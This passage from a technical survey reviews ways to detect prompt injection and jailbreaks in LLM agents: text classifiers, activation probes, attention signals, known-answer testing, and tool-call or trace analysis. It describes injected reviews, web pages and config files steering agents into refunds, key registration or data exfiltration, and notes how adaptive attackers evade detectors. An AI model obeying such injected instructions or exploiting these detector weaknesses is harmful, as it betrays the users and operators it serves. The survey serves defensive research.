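where *f* is the detector's score before its conversion to a probability, *m* is the margin by which the attacked page should score higher, and λ sets how much this term counts. The penalty is large when the two pages score alike. Since everything except the injection is the same in both, cues such as the page's topic or its ordinary buttons and menus can't reduce it. Chen and colleagues don't separate the contribution of this term from that of the training data as a whole, but the low false-positive rates on HTML are at least consistent with its helping.

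Operators can remove some misleading cues without retraining the detector. Liu found that, at the default threshold, stripping the field labels from tool outputs cut PIGuard's false-positive rate on AgentDojo from 20.0% to 6.7%, while it caught about as many attacks as before. At a 1% false-positive rate, it still caught only 3.0% of attacks, so removing the labels did not make it a good detector for this data.

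Nearly all the detection rates above come from fixed sets of attacks, and Liu describes such rates as upper bounds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that attackers could defeat most of 12 published defences by adapting to each one. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful in practice, since they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Many of the templated injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web are probably of that kind.

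## Detectors that read the model's internal activity or test its behaviour

A text detector uses only the wording of a request. An operator who runs the model that answers the request can also examine the numbers the model computes while processing it. A cruder approach, which doesn't need access to those numbers, is to give a model the suspect text along with a simple task and check whether the model still does the task.

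### Activations, attention and probes

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state or activations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small open model, has 28 layers and computes 3,584 numbers per token at each one. The layers also contain attention heads. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it, and these attention weights set how much information the head draws from each. The model computes all these numbers while processing the prompt, before it generates any output, so a detector that uses them can raise an alarm before any tool call.

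To turn thousands of numbers into a verdict, researchers train a small classifier called a probe. Most probes are linear:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the hidden state at one position, often the end of the prompt, *w* holds one learned weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. A fixed function converts the score into a probability. For training, researchers run the model on labelled examples, record *h* each time, and adjust *w* and *b* until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The language model itself doesn't change. Since it has to read the prompt anyway, the probe adds almost no computation.

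Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes of this kind for agents. They ran eight open models, with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, through AgentDojo's simulated tasks. Each example was a point at which a model was about to write, labelled by whether the latest tool result contained an injection. They trained the probes on eight combinations of task suite, attack and system prompt, then tested them on 16 others in which all three were new. The AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. On Qwen3-8B, 256 training examples were enough to reach 0.909.

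The most useful layer ranged from layer 2 of 32 in one model to layer 38 of 78 in another. Dong and colleagues chose which layer to report by its score on the test data, so their figures are somewhat optimistic. An operator would have to choose a layer using separate examples.

### Who can get at these numbers

Operators who run an open-weight model on their own machines can record its activations. Recording attention weights takes more work, because fast serving software usually computes them without storing them.

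A customer of a closed model sends text to the provider and gets text back, but the activations stay on the provider's servers. The provider can run probes on them, and OpenAI does something similar. Its system card for GPT-5.6 describes activation classifiers that monitor two of the models, Sol and Terra, and can intervene. Those classifiers focus on sensitive domains, not specifically on prompt injection.

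Dong and colleagues tested a possible way around this by giving Qwen3-8B the records of other models' sessions and applying the probe they had trained on it. The probe detected injections about as well as each of the other models' own probes. A shop that rents a closed model could therefore run a small open model beside it as a detector. But the probe would measure the small model's reaction, which is weak evidence of whether the closed model will obey the injection. It would in effect be another text classifier that takes the small model's hidden states as input.

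### What a near-perfect probe may have learned

A high AUROC shows that the probe can separate two sets of examples, but not which difference between them it is using. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) give an example in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. They replayed 80 recorded web-browsing sessions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can read screenshots, and placed a banner with an injected instruction on one screenshot per session. A linear probe then separated the attacked steps from the clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

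They went back and replaced each banner's text while keeping its position, font and colour. The same probe, without retraining, gave these results:

| Banner on the page | AUROC against clean pages | AUROC of the attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 0.998 | n/a |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

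The probe scored gibberish as high as an attack, so it had mostly learned to spot a certain kind of text banner, though the 0.718 means it may also have picked up some of the meaning. An earlier check had not revealed this problem. It used harmless banners that also differed in colour, length and tone, and these scored only 0.537 against clean pages, which seemed to show that the probe ignored harmless banners.

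For injections in the page's text or in tool results, the probe scored only 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier given just four numbers, all about prompt length and position in the session, scored a perfect 1.000, because one of the numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean twin, which is zero for every clean prompt. Operators have no clean twin to compare with, so this classifier is no use as a detector, but it shows that the test could be passed without using the text's content. When Li, Fan and Zhuang compared the injections with harmless insertions of roughly the same length, the probe tended to score the harmless ones higher.

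A deployed probe like this would probably raise false alarms on ordinary notices that resemble the training banners. It might also miss attacks that look different, since a probe trained only on the text injections scored 0.512, about chance, on the banners. The study is small, with 20 sessions in the test set, one main model and five harmless instructions, and the researchers thought of the controls after seeing the 0.998 score. With so few sessions, the true value behind the 0.489 score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.327 to 0.647.

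Dong and colleagues reply that 80 sessions are too few. In their own tests on Qwen3-8B, probes trained on small samples also did much better on training data than in new settings, and the gap narrowed as they added examples. With their largest training set, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.965 on material from two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDyn. This is decent evidence against a shortcut as crude as banner style, but weaker evidence that the probe can tell an attack from a legitimate instruction. Of 128 candidate descriptions, the one that best matched the Qwen3-8B probe's scores was that a tool output contains a directive about how the model should respond. A returns policy that tells the assistant what to ask customers for would also fit that description.

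### Presence and obedience

Even a probe that recognises injections perfectly does not show whether the model will follow them. With this in mind, Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, compared five internal signals in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026). They used two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, with 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless prompts. Every prompt consisted of a trusted task followed by outside content. A language model judged each response, with a further check on doubtful cases, and counted an attack as successful only if the response visibly did what the attacker wanted. By this standard, 800 of the 2,000 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

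PIShield is a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones. Gupta and Tembey trained a probe on the output of Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words the model is close to outputting. Attention Tracker gives a higher score when selected attention heads attend less to the trusted instruction. The role-confusion score estimates how far the model represents outside text as though it were part of the system prompt. The fifth signal is Dong and colleagues' exposure probe.

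Each figure below is the AUROC for one group of attacks against the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
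| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and Attention Tracker score almost the same when all the attacks on Qwen are pooled (0.793 and 0.794), but PIShield is much better at detecting the attacks that failed and Attention Tracker at detecting the ones that worked. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for a model both to recognise and to reject, so a signal based on recognition can be strongest for the least dangerous attacks. Attention Tracker comes closer to measuring whether outside text is influencing the answer.

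That explanation is plausible, but the successful attacks also differ from the others in wording. To get enough successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed ones with strengthened versions that all followed one recipe. These make up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma, so a signal could score well partly by reacting to the recipe. Gupta and Tembey also adapted the methods to fit a common layout. This may explain why the exposure probe fell to 0.615 on Gemma's unsuccessful attacks, even though it was trained to respond to an injection whether or not it works.

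Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained a separate probe for each question. For every attention head they compute

*ρ* = *I* / (*I* + *D*),

where *I* is the attention that the last token of the prompt gives to the operator's instructions and *D* is the attention it gives to the data. (The full formula has a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) One probe takes these ratios and estimates whether an injection is present. The other learns only from attacked prompts, labelled by whether the model obeyed, and estimates whether it will obey this time. BASIS refuses a request only when both estimates exceed their thresholds.

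The test used Qwen3-8B, a simple task (judging the sentiment of a text) and six versions of the operator's instructions. Under the first version, 322 of 500 attacks failed without any defence. Detectors that look only for an injection refused 89% to 100% of those 322 requests, although the model would have completed them correctly. BASIS refused 12.4% of them.

However, BASIS lets some successful attacks through. Qin and colleagues report a rate of no more than 3.8% under any version, but they divide by all the attacks, including those that would have failed anyway. Under the third version, only 43 of the 500 attacks worked, and BASIS let through nine of them, which is 1.8% of all the attacks but about a fifth of the successful ones.

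The presence of an injection was also easy to detect in their test, where BASIS and Attention Tracker both scored an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models. In Gupta and Tembey's test, Attention Tracker's pooled scores were 0.794 and 0.707.

Whether a model will follow an injection looks harder to predict in agents, which may take many more steps after reading it. Gupta and Tembey report that Dong and colleagues' probes for Qwen3-8B reached 0.959 to 0.976 when trained to detect exposure, but only 0.825 to 0.891 when trained to predict whether the attack would succeed. Recognising the attack didn't reliably lead the model to defend against it. Of 634 turns in which the probe correctly flagged an injection, 47.0% had written reasoning that acknowledged the risk but no defensive action. In another 30.9%, the reasoning never mentioned the risk. Chen and colleagues found similar results with web pages.

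### Blocking and investigation

Suppose one of the reviews retrieved for the customer with the headphones contains an injection that the shop's model would ignore. If the shop blocks whenever an injection is present, she gets no answer, and anyone who can post a review can stop the assistant from answering every question that retrieves that review. To decide whether to block, the shop therefore wants to know whether the model is about to follow the injection, before it makes a tool call. That rules out signals that depend on the response, as the Jacobian lens version partly does.

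How far an operator should trust such a prediction depends on what the assistant can do. Missing one in five of the injections the model obeys might be tolerable if the worst outcome is a silly summary, but not if the model can issue refunds. In the refund case, the operator may prefer to block every request with a detected injection, even if the model is predicted to ignore it, and accept that some legitimate requests go unanswered. Or the operator may at least prefer to remove the suspect passage and have the model answer without it.

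An investigator needs to know both whether an injection was present and whether the model obeyed it. An injection is worth recording even when the attack fails, because the review containing it is still in the document store and may work on the next customer or after a change of model. Recording it also helps identify the account that posted the text. If the model obeyed, something in that session may need undoing. A prediction of obedience made before the response matters less by then, because the investigator can check what the model did.

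An alarm can also trigger a milder response than a refusal. When Dong and colleagues' probe flagged a turn, they inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning on that turn and the next three. On a difficult set of attacks, this cut the success rate against Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 92.4% to 89.7%. Inserting the warning at every turn reduced that share to 82.4%, so using the probe to decide when to warn preserved more of the model's ordinary performance. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the probe. A separate test used attacks that adapted to the model, but none were optimised against the probe itself. It is important to test such attacks, because adaptive attackers have beaten other published defences.

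### Jailbreaks

A model's internal activity also provides evidence of jailbreaks, where the suspect text is the user's own query. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, recorded hidden states and attention outputs from eight open models as they processed jailbreaks and harmless prompts. For each layer, they stacked the recordings into a three-dimensional array (prompt, position in the prompt, hidden-state dimension). They used tensor decomposition, a standard method, to reduce each prompt to 20 numbers and trained a classifier on those. The classifier separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in every model, starting from the early layers.

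They then used the classifiers to change how the model processed each new prompt, skipping every layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed, so that the model's own refusals wouldn't confuse the results. Out of 100 jailbreaks, 78 failed to produce harmful output, and 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got a proper answer. Skipping attention components instead of whole layers stopped 61 jailbreaks and preserved 92 harmless answers.

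The 78 counts the prompts for which skipping layers prevented harmful output, including cases where the model produced broken or repetitive text. It is not a detection rate. The study compares the two kinds of skipping but gives no count for the unmodified model, so some of the 78 might have failed anyway. With only 100 prompts, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 69% to 85%. The jailbreaks also came from the same public collection as those in the training set, and were mostly role-play and similar instructions. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that familiar jailbreaks produce recognisable activations, but it provides little evidence about new ones.

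### Known-answer testing

An operator can also test a text for injections by giving it to a model and checking the output. In known-answer testing, the operator generates a random string and asks a separate detection model to repeat it while ignoring the suspect text that follows. If the string is missing from the output, the model has probably followed some other instruction, and the operator flags the text. The test needs no access to activations, so customers of closed models can use it, but it requires an extra model call for each text.

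The test works only if the detection model is easy to hijack. Qin and colleagues ran it on their six models and got AUROCs of 0.980 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.978 for Mistral Nemo, but 0.611 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.500 for all three Qwen3 models. The Qwen3 models repeated the string whether or not an injection was present. The test therefore becomes less effective as models become more resistant to injections.

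Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, responded by making the detection model deliberately gullible. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B so that the secret string became more likely after clean data and less likely after data containing an injection. If *ℓ* is the model's error in reproducing the string, training minimises

*β* × (average *ℓ* on clean data) − (average *ℓ* on injected data),

where *β* sets how much false alarms count. The injected examples change during training. In each round, the researchers first search for injections that would pass the test and still mislead the application's main model, then update the detection model to catch them.

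DataSentinel was tested on seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, against nine known kinds of attack. It raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of any kind of attack. The ordinary version of the detection test had false-positive rates of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of computer-optimised attacks. DataSentinel did less well when the attacker wanted the application to perform its usual task but get it wrong, for example by passing a spam message as genuine. Such an attack may contain no new instruction for the detection model to follow.

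Liu and colleagues also tried three attacks adapted to the detector and reported that it remained effective whenever the injected task differed from the intended one. Three months later, in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) found a structural weakness in known-answer testing. The weakness let an informed attacker cut the detection rate to as little as 1.5%, and fine-tuning like DataSentinel's tends to make it worse.

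## Detectors that read tool calls and application traces

The detectors covered so far examine a model's input or how the model reacts to that input. An operator can also examine which tools the assistant called, in what order and with what arguments, and what the tools returned. The application usually runs the tools itself, so the operator can keep these records even when another company runs the model. But most of these detectors need the record of a finished session, so they can show that an assistant sent a refund to the wrong person but can't prevent the refund.

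### What a trace contains

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for traces, metrics and logs, so that monitoring products from different companies can work with the same records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* extend those formats to AI applications. A span is one timed step of a trace. Running an agent, calling a model and calling a tool each produce a span, while token usage and duration are recorded as metrics (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*). Searching a document store also has its own kind of span.

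For the customer asking about her headphones, the conventions would give the shop roughly these records:

| Step | In a default trace | Only if the operator opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Identifier of the document store, duration | Search text; identifiers and relevance scores of the returned documents |
| Model call | Provider, model, input and output token counts, the reason the model stopped, duration | System prompt, messages, the model's output, the list of available tools |
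| Tool call | Tool name, type and description, duration | Arguments and result |

The right-hand column contains all the text that could include an injection, except a tool's description. OpenTelemetry explains that prompts and outputs are often large and sensitive, so software "SHOULD NOT capture them by default". Developers can leave this content out, record it in the spans, or store it elsewhere under separate access controls and put a reference in the span. The conventions recommend the last option for production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic.

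Even the identifiers of the retrieved documents are optional. The shop could learn from a default trace that the assistant searched its document store, but not which reviews came back. An operator has to change the settings to follow Zhang and colleagues' advice and keep those identifiers.

The conventions are still provisional. OpenTelemetry now maintains them in a separate repository, according to *Moved*, a notice on the old page. In August 2026 the software vendor TrueFoundry described the newer version as in development, with content capture still opt-in.

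A default trace can reveal an attack that changes which steps run. If an injected review caused the shop's assistant to issue a refund, the trace would contain an unexpected refund span. But if the injection only changed the delivery address in a call the assistant would have made anyway, the spans would have the same names in the same order as in a normal run.

### Metadata and content in tool-call traffic

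*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much worse a detector performs when it has only metadata. Zavrak represented each agent session as a graph whose nodes are tool calls. One kind of edge joins consecutive calls. The other joins two calls when text from the earlier call's response reappears in the later call's arguments, as when an agent looks up a file name and then opens that file.

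Each node had one of two descriptions. The metadata version contained the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of its arguments. The content version contained a sentence embedding of the arguments and another of the response. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, 384 here, that a small language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The model received only the first 512 characters of each text.

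The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web search, and supplied 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. Zavrak trained three graph neural networks, which adjust each node's numbers using those of its neighbours before scoring the whole session. For comparison, Zavrak also tested an ordinary neural network and four standard classifiers without the edges, using only the average and maximum of each embedding number across the session. Two of the classifiers, random forest and XGBoost, are tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

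On tasks absent from training, a graph network given only metadata reached an AUROC of 0.640. With content, the detectors did much better:

| Detector using content | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| GraphSAGE (graph network) | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
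| GCN (graph network) | 0.902 | 78.9% | 13.1% |
| Neural network without a graph | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| GAT (graph network) | 0.891 | 83.2% | 17.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.891 | 77.7% | 18.0% |

The graph added little, since the neural network without one did about as well as the graph networks. Most of the useful information was in the text. This makes sense for RAS-Eval, where attacks mostly replace a value or falsify a response and don't change which tools the agent calls.

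The metadata score is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.106 across three runs of only 16 tasks each. It also only approximates how much a default OpenTelemetry trace can reveal, because Zavrak's metadata had no timings or token counts but included a hash of the arguments, which a default trace lacks. The result still suggests that tool names and sizes may not be enough for operators who record no content.

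The content scores may be somewhat too high because all the attacked sessions came from one model, glm-4-flash, while the harmless ones came from eight. A detector could score well partly by recognising how glm-4-flash writes. Zavrak found that metadata did not identify the model, but the dataset has too few harmless glm-4-flash sessions to settle the question for content by comparing them with the attacked ones.

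Even the best detector, XGBoost, would be impractical at its default threshold. If 100 of 100,000 sessions again contained an attack, it would catch 93 and raise about 7,100 false alarms, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be real. An operator could choose a stricter threshold, but Zavrak does not report how many attacks XGBoost catches at a 1% false-positive rate.

Training also takes a fair number of labelled attacks. In a separate test, a graph network scored 0.944 with all the training labels and 0.800 with a tenth of them. Zavrak tried to reduce the number of labels needed by first training the network on unlabelled harmless sessions, but that version scored only 0.686 with a tenth of the labels.

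### Memorised tasks

When Zavrak split the sessions at random, the metadata score rose from 0.640 to 0.898. With only 80 tasks and more than 4,000 sessions, a random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and test sets. Different tasks use different tools, so the tool names and argument hashes help reveal a session's task. If some tasks have a larger share of attacked sessions than others, the detector can predict the label from the task without learning anything about attacks, which doesn't help with a new task.

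Content detectors also benefited, but less. The GAT's score rose from 0.891 to 0.992. To prevent this, Zavrak put each task entirely in one set, with 70% for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for testing.

A shop whose assistant handles the same few tasks every day probably wouldn't get the higher metadata score, even though the assistant will rarely be given a new task. The link between task and label comes from how attacks are distributed across tasks in the benchmark, and real attackers have no reason to follow that distribution.

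### How far the result applies to indirect injection

In RAS-Eval, the attacker tampers with the tool traffic. Of the attacks, 7.2% change the arguments of a call, 11.1% change the response and 81.9% change both. A falsified response can mislead the agent without containing an instruction, for example by reporting that a failed safety check passed. An attacker can change the arguments of a call without influencing the model.

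An indirect injection arrives as text in a tool's response and has to make the model issue a different call, so RAS-Eval's altered responses are the closest match. GraphSAGE caught 81.8% of the attacks that changed only the response, 86.9% of those that changed both the response and the arguments, and 36.8% of those that changed only the arguments. These figures come from a single run, and the last is based on 57 sessions. The low rate for argument-only attacks still points to a likely weakness, because the only visible effect of a successful injection may be a different email address in an otherwise normal call.

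Zavrak also used ATBench, a set of about 1,000 sessions whose attacks do include indirect injections, along with jailbreaks and malicious tools. The best detector, a random forest, reached an AUROC of only 0.784. It caught 61.3% of attacks and flagged 21.1% of harmless sessions. Zavrak attributes the drop to subtler attacks and shorter sessions, typically two or three tool calls. Since ATBench mixes several kinds of attack, the score doesn't measure detection of indirect injection alone, but it is a reason for caution that outweighs the encouraging 0.975 on RAS-Eval.

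### Too few examples of ordinary work

Del Rosario (2025), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained a language model to read whole traces and catch sequences of steps that look harmless individually but suspicious together. For example, one agent might query a database, a second compress the result and a third upload it to an outside address. Del Rosario fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter security model on 80,851 examples, including 35,026 synthetic OpenTelemetry-style traces. The model's score on a 70-question test of security knowledge rose from 42.9% to 74.3%.

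Knowing the subject did not make it a good detector. Del Rosario gave it 30 traces, half of them malicious, and asked it to label each one benign, suspicious or malicious:

| Actual type | Labelled benign | Labelled suspicious | Labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (15) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Malicious (15) | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Zavrak cites this study for its 66.7% false-positive rate. The figure is correct, since the model labelled 10 of the 15 benign traces "malicious", but the full results are worse. The model labelled none of the 30 traces benign, so an operator who investigated both "suspicious" and "malicious" traces would have to investigate all of them. With only 15 benign traces, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 88%.

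Some of the false alarms were for ordinary work. When a workflow queried a database, made a PDF and emailed it, the model labelled this as data exfiltration. It also labelled a routine software deployment as privilege escalation. Yet when a trace showed an agent reading a system's password file and sending data to an attacker's address, the model classified it as only suspicious.

Del Rosario blames the training data, estimating that 90% of it concerned attacks. One revised prompt, which told the model that most business workflows are harmless and added worked examples, left all the totals unchanged. Del Rosario had not yet retrained the model on balanced data, so the cause is not established. The 90% estimate is hard to reconcile with the paper's list of sources, in which general helpfulness and factuality data make up nearly a quarter of the examples. A shortage of ordinary workflow traces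 is still a plausible explanation.

### Learning from normal runs

Another approach is to learn from normal runs and flag departures from them. *TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that follow a fairly fixed workflow. The system uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which an operator can collect at a gateway.

One of the agents used to test TraceAegis directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description and then contacts one or more departments. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety may need both orthopaedics and psychiatry, in either order. TraceAegis arranges the tools in levels according to their order in past runs and treats tools on the same level as interchangeable. It then splits each run into shorter paths, such as "keywords, description, orthopaedics" and "keywords, description, psychiatry",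 so it doesn't need a separate template for every combination and ordering of departments.

A language model then summarises the conditions under which each path occurs. If one patient with knee pain and another with arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the rule for that path lists both symptoms. TraceAegis first flags any new run containing a path it hasn't seen before, such as one that contacts a department before looking up the symptoms. If all the paths are familiar, it checks the run against these conditions, so it can also flag a run in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

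The researchers tested TraceAegis on this agent and on one that submits purchasing requests. For each, they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs followed an unfamiliar path, and half followed a familiar path with a slightly altered request or response. The table compares TraceAegis with the same language model without it. Each cell gives the share of abnormal runs caught, then the false-positive rate, calculated from the paper's precision, recall and accuracy figures.

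| Agent and language model | Model alone | With TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 77.7% / 2.0% | 97.0% / 7.7% |
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 77.7% / 5.0% | 96.3% / 3.3% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49.0% / 2.3% | 93.3% / 6.0% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 75.7% / 4.0% | 93.3% / 7.0% |

TraceAegis caught many more abnormal runs, though in three of the four cases it also raised more false alarms. When TraceAegis did not divide runs into levels, GPT-OSS-120B's F1 score fell from 0.948 to 0.499, because the rules mixed together visits to several departments.

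Not all of these abnormal runs are attacks. A triage tool that sends a patient with a cough to psychiatry may just be faulty, and TraceAegis would flag the run either way. Some evidence also comes from real attacks during a security exercise at a technology company, where testers hid instructions in material read by an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, a configuration file caused the agent to write its report before it had finished checking the code. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such anomalies in the agent's workflow (94.3%), but Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate for the exercise.

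TraceAegis requires an operator to collect many clean runs for each agent and keep the rules up to date. A legitimate new path looks abnormal until the system has learned it. New observations can add relationships between tools but never remove one, so an attack in the training records would be learned as normal behaviour. The method also suits a clinic's triage process better than an assistant that handles open-ended requests. If the shop's assistant often looks up an order and then issues a refund, an injected refund would follow a familiar path. TraceAegis would catch it only if it had a rule that refunds normally follow a customer's request.

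### Comparing actions with the user's request

In *AgentTracer*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge each action against the user's request. Their system is for investigators who have already noticed a suspicious tool call, such as a deleted file, and want to know whether an injection caused it and where the injection came from.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to a code repository. An instruction on the website causes the agent to register an attacker's access key and later clear its working memory, while it continues the upload. The legitimate and malicious calls alternate in the log. Some of them, such as clearing the memory, have no parameters, so an investigator can't connect them to the others by looking for shared data.

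AgentTracer first finds the user request that preceded the suspicious call. It then uses the agent's written reasoning to work out which earlier result led to each call, and links the calls in a graph. Next, it drafts a list of what the request authorises. A request to email a report implies permission to find and read the report, even though the user didn't mention those steps. AgentTracer fills in such unstated steps using a knowledge base covering 11 types of operation, such as reading, deleting and sending. For each type, it describes which steps may come before or after the operation, what the operation may act on and what conditions to check.

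A call counts as misaligned if its action, its target or one of its conditions conflicts with that list. AgentTracer traces the misaligned calls back from the suspicious one. If they lead to outside content, such as the website, it reports an injection and the step where the content entered. Otherwise, it treats the suspicious call as the agent's mistake.

The researchers tested AgentTracer on 600 successful attacks from two benchmarks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent, mixed into records of 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. It located the exact entry point in 94.17% of cases. On average, 93.56% of the calls it assigned to an attack belonged to that attack, and it found 90.25% of an attack's calls. In a smaller comparison on 100 attacks, it found the entry point in 94% of cases, compared with 76% for the best earlier tracing method and 70% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, working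 directly from the logs.

Replacing the structured list of permissions with a language model's direct judgement cut entry-point accuracy from 91% to 64% on another 100 attacks. Much of the accuracy therefore depends on the knowledge base, which somebody has to build by examining the tools, their inputs and their effects. The system also needs the agent's written reasoning, which not every agent records. Linking calls by their order in time instead reduced accuracy to 74%.

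Yao and colleagues report that the alignment check wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.52%) in 100 sessions without injections. They excluded another 25 flagged steps in which the agent had strayed from the request on its own. An operator using the check as an alarm would see all 38 flags, on 9.6% of steps, though none came from an attack. AgentTracer reports an injection only when it can trace the flagged step back to outside content, which should remove many of these flags. But the study doesn't include suspicious events with innocent causes, so it gives no false-positive rate for the complete system.

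AgentTracer does not cover injections that only change the assistant's reply, because they produce no tool call to investigate. It can also miss what happens inside a tool. If an agent runs malicious code, the code may change files or contact other machines without producing further tool calls. To see those actions, an investigator would need system-call records linked to the tool call that started the code.

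### Finding the step where an injection took effect

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes a detector that reads the log of a finished session and estimates the probability that an injection took control of the agent. It also labels each step as benign, injection point (where the malicious text arrived), hijacked (an action that served the attacker) or failed injection (an injection the agent resisted). The detector needs neither a suspicious call to start from nor a list of permissions.

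For each step, a ready-made embedding model converts the tool name, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments and the result into 768 numbers. DriftNet adds four more that describe whether the arguments contain email addresses or links, and whether these lie outside the user's known contacts and organisation. These help because forwarding a document to a colleague and forwarding it to an attacker can look almost identical in text. A small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, then processes all the steps together. It has fewer than 2 million trained parameters, so it needs much less computation than a language model acting as judge.

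Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained and tested it on AgentDrift, their collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions involving email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. The test tasks did not appear in the training set. For comparison, they also trained a simple classifier on six features, including the number of outside recipients and the presence of suspicious keywords.

| Type of session | Flagged by simple classifier | Flagged by DriftNet |
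|---|---|---|
| Successful attack (775) | 57.9% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary (525) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Attack that the agent resisted (218) | 17.0% | 0% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking (204) | 8.3% | 2.9% |

DriftNet's F1 score was 0.983, and it identified the exact injection point in 98.7% of the successful attacks. It also correctly labelled all 218 injections that the agent resisted. Telling whether an agent obeyed an injection or only read it is easier for DriftNet than for a probe, which has to predict this from activations, because the log already contains what the agent did after reading the injection.

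DriftNet improved most on the simple classifier when attacks were less obvious. When an agent obeyed the injection for only one or two steps and then returned to the user's task, the simple classifier caught 11.1% of attacks and DriftNet caught 98.6%. When the agent waited several steps before acting on the injection, the figures were 17.1% and 93.2%. DriftNet missed 12 attacks in total. In nine of them, the step labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction, so those misses may be due to labelling errors.

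These results are hard to extend to real services. A single model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all the sessions, and none has more than 11 steps. Keeping the test tasks out of training prevents the memorisation that Zavrak found, but a detector could still use the setting of an AgentDrift session as a shortcut. Each setting is invented, with its own people and companies, and sessions from the same setting tend to be of the same type. Guessing from the setting alone would separate attacks from other sessions with 86.9% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for always giving the most common answer.

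DriftNet's four added features contain no names, but the text it reads does, so its session-level score may partly depend on this shortcut. The shortcut can't explain how DriftNet finds the right step within a session, so the 98.7% is stronger evidence that it learned something about injections. Pinjari and Saint-Germain have not tested DriftNet against attackers who know about it, or on services without a contact list. It could in principle run during a session, but they have tested it only on complete logs.

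## Detectors that read operating-system, service and hardware telemetry

Detectors that read tool calls, such as AgentTracer, can miss what happens inside a tool. The machines running the tool also record what it does, but these records usually contain little or none of the text that carried the injection, so a detector has to infer the injection from its effects.

| Evidence | What it records | What ties it to one request | What a detector compares it with |
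|---|---|---|---|
| Service metrics | Each service's processor use, memory use, response times and errors | Time: the readings taken closest to the request | Labelled examples of normal and attacked traffic |
| Service logs | Events such as a failed login or a rejected database query | A request identifier or a timestamp | Labelled examples |
| Request paths | Which services handled the request and which called which | The trace identifier that services pass along | Labelled examples |
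| System calls | Files opened, programs started, connections made | Process ancestry, or a separate container for each session | Fixed rules, the model's messages or the user's request |
| Electromagnetic emissions | Radio signals from the processor and memory | A schedule of what the machine should be doing | Recordings of known tasks |

### Metrics, logs and request paths

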